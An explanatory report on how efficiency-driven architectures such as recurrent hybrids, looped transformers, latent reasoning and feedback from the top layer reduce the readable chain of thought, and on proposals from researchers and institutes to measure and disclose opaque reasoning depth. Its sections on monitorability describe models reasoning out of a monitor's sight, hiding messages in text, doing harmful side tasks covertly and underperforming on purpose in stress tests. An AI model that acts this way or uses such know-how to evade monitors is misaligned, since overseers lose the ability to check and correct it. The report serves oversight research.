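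Recurrence makes prefix caching harder. Many requests begin with the same text, such as a long set of instructions or the files of a program, and a server can save time by processing this text once and reusing the cache. The KV cache has separate entries for each token, so the server can cut it off wherever two requests begin to differ. A recurrent state is a single mixture of everything read so far, so the server can resume only from a point where it saved a copy.

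Suppose two requests share their first 5,000 tokens, and the server saved the state after 4,000 and 6,000 tokens of the first request. For the second request, the server has to start from the copy at 4,000 and reprocess the next 1,000 tokens. Saving copies more often would reduce this waste but use more memory. One copy of K3's state takes up 54 MB per GPU, as much as the attention cache for 2,000 tokens.

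vLLM (2026), another open-source program for running models, needed changes to its core to support K3. It can now save the recurrent state less often than it saves blocks of the attention cache, and still reuse part of an earlier text. The money at stake is considerable. Kimi (2026) charges $0.30 per million input tokens if the server can reuse earlier work and $3.00 if it can't, and reports reuse rates above 90% for coding. At exactly 90%, the average price is $0.57, less than a fifth of the full price. A hybrid that couldn't reuse shared text might lose much of what it saves elsewhere.

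### MiniMax's return to full attention

The Chinese company MiniMax used Lightning Attention, a form of linear attention, in its M1 model but went back to full attention in every layer of its successor, M2. M2 has 62 layers and 229.9 billion parameters, of which 9.8 billion are active for each token (Raschka, *MiniMax M2 Technical Report Notes*). The return to full attention drew so many questions that the head of pretraining answered them publicly (Sun, *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?*).

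MiniMax (2025) said that more efficient forms of attention still had "some way to go" before they could clearly beat full attention in a large commercial system. The technology news site VentureBeat reports that in MiniMax's tests, these methods badly damaged multi-hop reasoning, which means connecting several clues from different parts of a long document. MiniMax accepted the extra computation of full attention to keep that ability.

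MiniMax's finding doesn't necessarily contradict the results for Kimi Linear. The two companies tested different layers, and in Zhang and colleagues' own comparison, one hybrid beat full attention on long texts while the other lost to it. General benchmarks could also miss the damage MiniMax saw, since a model can retrieve a single fact reliably and still fail to combine four. The finding is a good reason to test multi-hop reasoning separately before adopting a hybrid, but it is weak evidence that all recurrent layers have this problem.

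MiniMax wrote that it was still working on efficient attention, but some readers took M2 as proof that such methods had failed. tscholak (2025), whose own team was building hybrids, objected in *Trouble in LA LA Land* that MiniMax had never claimed this. MiniMax changed course again within a year. *MiniMax Goes Sparse* (2026) describes a diagram that the company's head of research and development posted in May 2026, ahead of the next model, M3. The diagram gives MiniMax's own figures for texts of a million tokens, with speed gains of 9.7 times for reading the input and 15.6 times for generating output.

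M3 uses sparse attention, in which each token attends to only some of the earlier tokens. MiniMax therefore gave up full attention without returning to a recurrent state. M3's speed figures can't be compared directly with Kimi Linear's, because the models and baselines differ. But if M3's figures are accurate, a developer can get much of a hybrid's speed from attention alone. Sparse attention generally saves less memory than a hybrid does, because the model may need any of the stored entries later.

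### Loops and feedback from the top layer

The gains from looping depend heavily on the baseline. A looped model usually beats an ordinary model with the same number of parameters, but it also does more computation. For a developer with a fixed budget, the fairer comparison is with an ordinary model that uses the same amount of computation.

Huginn has 3.5 billion parameters. In its developers' tests, more loops improved its results on reasoning problems, up to the amount of computation that an ordinary model with 50 billion parameters would use. The comparison covers only computation, so it doesn't mean that Huginn performs like a 50-billion-parameter model.

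According to their developers, the Ouro models, with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters, match ordinary models with up to 12 billion. The larger Ouro runs its layers four times per token, so it needs roughly as much computation as an ordinary model with $4 \times 2.6 = 10.4$ billion parameters. By this estimate, looping saved most of the memory for weights but little of the computation. The comparison is also loose because the ordinary models were trained on different data. Adding more loops may help very little. In tests by Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang, doubling Ouro's loops raised average accuracy by less than a point.

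Looping also increases the cache if every loop stores its own keys and values. The 48-layer transformer from the memory calculation would need 48 GiB for 131,072 tokens if it ran its layers twice, instead of 24 GiB. *BeNice! Closing Looping's Inference-Memory Gap via KV-Sharing* (2026) addresses this by sharing keys and values. MBaert pointed out that sharing them between loops can also let late results reach early computation at the next token. This could remove the limit on unread reasoning, depending on which loops share.

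None of this evidence says how much GPT-6 Astra gains from its reported loops, because OpenAI has published no matched model without them.

*Full-bandwidth transformer* (2026) tests another way of reusing results. A small gate combines the last layer's vector with the sampled token to form the next input. The model still writes a token at every step, but results from late layers no longer have to fit into that token's roughly 17 bits to reach the first layer again.

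This feedback complicates training. A transformer normally processes all the tokens of a training text at once, but here each input requires a vector that the model hasn't computed yet. The researchers therefore run several passes over the same text, each using the vectors from the previous pass. They introduce the feedback only late in pretraining. Mozer and colleagues similarly proposed adding recurrent connections to a model that had first been trained in parallel.

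The models had a billion parameters and trained on up to 400 billion tokens. With equal data and nearly equal parameters, the models with feedback predicted text better than ordinary transformers and did better in mathematics and coding. They matched or came close to ordinary transformers trained on about 1.5 times as many tokens, and took hardly any longer to generate each token.

Nobody has shown that the full-bandwidth design does better than an ordinary transformer with equal training compute. When a reader asked about this on the paper's discussion page, one of the researchers replied that they had lacked the compute for a proper scaling study. The researcher cited a full-bandwidth model trained on 400 billion tokens that did about as well as a model trained on a trillion, but acknowledged that the best way to use extra compute was still unclear. If half of the training needed a second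 pass, total compute would rise by half. An ordinary transformer could use the same compute to train on 1.5 times as many tokens, which would cancel the typical gain. The design would still appeal to a developer who has run out of good training text.

The full-bandwidth model also wrote shorter chains of thought with equal or better accuracy. This is a saving for users, but it leaves a monitor with less to read. The missing text also matters more because the feedback path lets computation that isn't written out pass through all the layers again at every token. Under the rules for NLS depth, 1,000 tokens from a 100-layer model of this kind would have about the same depth as 1,000 latent reasoning steps, although this model also produces a word at every step.

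### The price of written reasoning

At K3's rate of $15 per million output tokens, a 10,000-token chain of thought costs 15 cents, and the user has to wait while the model generates it. If hidden state let the model write half as many tokens at the same price and speed per token, it would halve both the cost and the wait.

However, looping through the layers can increase the computation per token. If a model runs all its layers $k$ times for each token and writes $n$ tokens, its computation grows roughly with $k \times n$. A model that loops four times must therefore write less than a quarter of the text to save any computation. If each loop has its own cache, the memory used for reasoning grows in the same way. Looping makes written reasoning cheaper only if it shortens the text by more than a factor of $k$, or if having fewer weights makes the model cheaper to run.

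Latent reasoning can save more computation, because each step takes about as much as one written token but may replace a whole line of working. In experiments by Ferreira and colleagues, six latent steps replaced about three written calculations, and accuracy in mathematics fell by about six percentage points. These problems needed only a few dozen written tokens, so the result doesn't establish how many latent steps would replace a chain of thought of 10,000 tokens, or how much accuracy would be lost.

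The full-bandwidth transformer competes more directly with written reasoning, because its developers report that it produces shorter text with no loss of accuracy and little extra computation per token. But only the developers have reported this result, and they tested models with a billion parameters, far smaller than the models whose reasoning overseers most need to read.

Text can also save memory. Delethink has a model reason in chunks of about 8,000 tokens and clears the cache between them. This would keep the 48-layer transformer's cache at about 1.5 GiB however long it reasons, a quarter of what the hybrid needs for a single text of 131,072 tokens. The method works for the model's own reasoning, but a long document from a user is harder, because the model loses whatever it doesn't carry over and can't predict which details a later question will require.

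## What researchers ask developers to do

Safety researchers have asked developers to consider monitorability when they choose an architecture, and to tell outsiders what they have chosen. They ask this because a developer that moves reasoning from text into hidden state benefits from the efficiency gains, while other people share the risk if the model becomes harder to oversee. These requests rest on expert judgment, and none includes a way to test whether following it made a model safer.

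### A decision on the record

Korbak and colleagues, including OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, ask developers to build evaluations of monitorability, publish the results in system cards, and use the scores when deciding whether to train or deploy a model. Their request about architecture is mildly worded. They say developers "might consider whether to proceed" with a design that lacks a monitorable chain of thought, and then document the decision in the system card if they deploy the model.

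A developer could therefore adopt latent reasoning, explain why, and still have followed the advice. A model used only inside the company would need no explanation. Korbak and colleagues also suggest going back to an earlier version of a model if monitorability falls during training. That would help if the training caused the fall, but not if the architecture did, because every saved version has the same architecture. They acknowledge that nobody knows how much monitorability is enough for safety in a given setting. They also wrote as individuals, so the paper doesn't commit their employers to anything.

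*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) describes an easy way for developers to start measuring monitorability. They can prompt any capable language model to score a chain of thought on legibility, which is whether a reader can follow the text, and coverage, which is whether the text contains the reasoning needed to reach the answer. Both scores are proxies, because a model could write a clear and complete argument that had little to do with how it reached its answer.

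The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for companies that build advanced AI, goes further in an issue brief on monitorability. It recommends that developers prefer architectures that need a chain of thought for serial reasoning, "all else equal", until interpretability methods offer similar insight. It adds that other considerations may override this preference. It gives the example of avoiding a change that would make a model slightly more capable but its chain of thought much less legible. Most developers would find that choice easy, but the brief offers little guidance on harder ones, such as a design that halves costs and makes the chain of thought slightly less informative.

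The Forum's recommendation also sets a yes-or-no test for something that varies by degree. COCONUT clearly fails the test because it can reason at length without writing text. A transformer that loops its layers twice still needs text for long reasoning, as does one that loops them eight times if the loops don't share a cache. A developer could keep adding loops and pass the test at every step, which is one reason to report a number as well as a yes-or-no answer.

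### The AI Security Institute's assessment

In May 2026, the UK AI Security Institute published *Loss of Oversight*, a broader assessment of how oversight might weaken. Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues interviewed 25 experts from AI companies, government, non-profits and universities, reviewed the literature, and added their own analysis. They conclude that current oversight depends on properties of AI systems that are likely to erode unless someone intervenes, and they identify more than twenty ways this could happen.

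Several of these involve hidden state. Models might begin to reason in vectors, store memories in vectors (as RPMem does), or keep changing their weights between sessions. Today's systems store memories and exchange messages in text. The institute's summary, *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, says architectures for reasoning in hidden internal states would severely weaken current monitoring if they emerged. The experts disagreed about whether such architectures will become dominant.

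The institute is thus more confident about the effect of latent reasoning than about whether it will come into use. The effect appeared milder in the matched experiments on small latent models, but these covered only short problems with labelled examples.

The report rates each pathway for likelihood and severity. "Likely" means a 55–75% chance that the problem reaches the stated severity before AI systems fully automate AI research. The highest of the four severity ratings means the problem would substantially compromise a source of oversight and leave no clear fallback. These ratings are the researchers' judgments and don't extend to systems far more capable than people.

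The overall conclusion can be more certain than any single pathway. If oversight could weaken in twenty independent ways, each with a 10% chance, the chance of at least one would be

$1 - 0.9^{20} \approx 0.88$

The figures are only illustrative. Growing capability drives many of the real pathways, so they are not independent and several could occur together. But an overseer who loses one source of evidence may still have others, which is why Taylor and colleagues recommend a varied set of methods.

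They also advise developers to keep reasoning and memory in text where possible, and to keep logs detailed enough to reproduce and investigate worrying behaviour. They recommend forecasting whether the properties behind a safety argument will still hold in future models, so that developers notice if the argument stops working. Taylor notes that the experts interviewed don't necessarily endorse these recommendations. He is personally fairly positive about the present, because he thinks overseers can usually catch AI systems when they deliberately do something bad.

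### Disclosing depth without disclosing the design

Redwood Research made a more specific proposal in September 2026, shortly after the press report about Astra. It asks companies to do three things:

- **Report on architecture.** Companies would publish enough information, checked by an outside party, for scientists to judge how much unread reasoning or communication their models could do.
- **Share evidence on monitorability.** Outside experts would see the full experimental results, run tests of their own and publish their findings, with trade secrets removed. This might happen every six months.
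- **Publish a policy.** Each company would say which architectures it considers risky, what evidence would reassure it, and how it intends to trade performance against monitorability.

The proposal covers every general-purpose model, including research prototypes, that is at least as capable as the best public model from six months earlier. It would therefore cover internal models that Korbak and colleagues' recommendations miss. It would also give outsiders a warning while a company could still easily abandon a design.

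Redwood suggests that the report on architecture give the model's opaque serial depth, the length of its longest unread chain of computation. The outside party could check this without seeing the design, by interviewing employees and giving them a way to report false statements. The company would also publish its calculation method and apply it to open-weight models, so an outsider could check the method directly. The figure for the secret model would still depend on what employees said, which is weaker evidence than inspecting the code. But the interviews would make a false report riskier, since many engineers would know the truth.

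Redwood recommends that companies state a model's depth as a multiple of a public model's depth. The two published methods give Gemma 3 1B depths of 4,490 and 1,954. If a company reported only that a secret model had a depth of 9,000, outsiders couldn't tell whether it was twice as deep as Gemma or 4.6 times as deep. A ratio removes this ambiguity if the company uses the same method for both models.

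Sheffield and colleagues also ask the company to optimize both estimates in the same way and to a similar degree. If it searched hard for a shallow circuit for its own model but used a crude bound for the public one, the ratio would be too low.

Pachocki's factor of two for Astra is a ratio of this kind, but it compares Astra with GPT-4, an older model whose depth is secret. Sheffield and colleagues think OpenAI's best models just before Astra may have been as deep as GPT-4 or somewhat shallower, so Astra could be two or three times as deep as its immediate predecessors. A comparison with an open-weight model would be more informative.

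Engels and colleagues give two ratios for DiffusionGemma, 1.1 and 28.6, which differ because of which points in the computation are counted as readable. Companies would therefore have to publish their rule for counting them along with the ratio. Sheffield and colleagues add that a company should say when it trains a shallow model on the outputs of a deep one. The shallow model might pick up skills it could not have learned on its own, such as hiding messages in ordinary text.

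Redwood also wants companies to say whether their models exchange vectors, share vector memories or receive parts of each other's KV caches, because depth is a poor measure of communication between models.

A company could measure what models can do without writing out their reasoning, either alongside depth or instead of it. Redwood suggests scoring models with and without a chain of thought on a common scale, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Suppose the two scores have usually risen together, point for point. If a new training method raises the overall score by 3 points and the score without a chain of thought by 9, it has mostly improved the model's unwritten reasoning. This measure would also detect the effects of training changes that leave depth the same.

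### Testing whether a model can hide

Redwood sketches a stress test for gathering evidence on monitorability. Researchers give a model an ordinary task and a harmful side task, and ask it to complete both without a monitor noticing. They then make the test harder for the monitor in stages, first by telling the model to avoid detection, then by optimizing the prompt, and finally by training the model to do the side task covertly. The training matters because a model might otherwise do badly on purpose and seem less able to hide the side task than it is.

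Researchers could also start from real misbehaviour found in use and look for the largest reasoning step missing from the chain of thought. A test that takes more resources would give auditors a model with a hidden flaw known to the testers, and see whether the auditors can explain what the model does, why, and under what conditions. Comparing two architectures this way would measure interpretability more directly than counting alarms does.

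Outside review of such evidence has some precedent. In *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, Redwood assessed OpenAI's analysis of cases where training had accidentally rewarded or penalized the chain of thought, and mostly agreed with OpenAI. The review also cites an assessment by METR, another outside evaluator, of an Anthropic risk report.

### Rules about architecture and rules about results

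Researchers who want a firm commitment disagree about what it should restrict. The forum post *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese* proposes a rule based on test results. Researchers would try hard to bring out a model's abilities, and the company could use the model internally only if it still could not complete sophisticated sabotage without a monitor catching it. The monitor could use any interpretability method the company uses in practice. This rule would allow latent reasoning if the company had a good enough way of reading vectors, and it would bar an ordinary transformer that had learned to hide its intentions.

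A reply to the post favours a rule about architecture, mainly because a company can run the sabotage test only after it has trained the model and has strong reasons to release it. Staff would then argue about whether the researchers had tried hard enough, and retraining with another architecture would be extremely expensive. A written chain of thought can also reveal behaviour that nobody thought to look for, which sabotage tests would miss.

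The post's response is that a design is easier to stop once there is clear evidence of harm. This argument depends on the evidence coming early, which it might not. Suppose the first generations of two architectures can both solve ten-minute problems without writing anything down. One architecture then doubles that length with each generation and the other triples it, reaching 40 and 90 minutes by the third. A test of the first generation would show no difference, and by the third the company might depend on the riskier design.

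Another commenter points out that unlimited serial depth has a precise mathematical definition, so a rule against it is feasible. A limit on depth would rule out the most extreme designs before they are trained, but a model within the limit could still be hard to monitor, as Astra's results suggest. The two kinds of rule therefore complement each other, and the reply that defends an architecture rule proposes adopting both.

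### Reasons to give architecture less weight

The main pressure against such rules is commercial, since hidden state can make answers cheaper and faster. Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese* (2026) describes text as a long-acknowledged bottleneck. The Frontier Model Forum says commercial pressure could end monitorability. A company that limits hidden state on its own risks losing customers to one that doesn't, which makes a shared limit more attractive than separate promises.

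Some people at OpenAI think that oversight should depend less on written reasoning in any case. Joshua Achiam has argued that the chain of thought was always too fragile to be a long-term safeguard, and that efforts to make models legible should go far beyond it. Astra's system card calls the model's underlying alignment the main safeguard in a large public release and monitoring an additional one. Yo Shavit of the OpenAI Foundation replied to Achiam that the fact that a useful method will eventually fail doesn't justify breaking it before a replacement exists.

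Shavit's argument is stronger than Achiam's on present evidence. Taylor and colleagues report that developers have started to use simple probes in some products, but that more advanced methods for examining a model's internals aren't ready for broad safety-critical use. Some of the best evidence about a model's alignment also currently comes from reading its reasoning. Achiam's argument is a better case for investing in other methods than for accepting hidden reasoning now.

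A more hopeful argument is that models learn in pretraining to use words as people do, and if this habit is strong enough, written reasoning could stay readable without special protection. Korbak and colleagues rely on this habit but don't go that far, because they expect that heavy training that rewards only correct answers could make the text drift away from ordinary language. The habit also protects only reasoning that a model still writes in words, so it gives little assurance about reasoning in vectors that never have to become tokens.

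### Promises and proposals for binding rules

The recommendations from Korbak and colleagues, the AI Security Institute, Redwood and the Frontier Model Forum don't bind any developer. OpenAI has voluntarily promised in Astra's system card that it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit" without new ways to show that a model's alignment carries over to new situations. The promise doesn't specify a score at which OpenAI would stop, and it doesn't rule out any architecture.

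Tomek Korbak wants the leading companies to jointly commit to never training a frontier-scale language model that is recurrent or otherwise unmonitorable. The wording would matter, because a literal ban on recurrence would cover Kimi K3, even though its linear recurrent layers add only moderate depth and it still reasons in text. A ban on "neuralese" might miss a looped transformer that shares its cache and so builds up a long chain of unread computation while writing filler. A limit on depth over a whole response would handle both cases better.

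Pachocki has called for widely mandated safety standards, which outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce. In *Suspicious Minds*, Winter (2026) argues that advances in AI capabilities must not reduce people's ability to scrutinize the systems. A legal standard could require audited depth figures sooner than a particular level of monitorability, because a regulator can set a method for calculating depth before anyone agrees on how much monitorability is enough.
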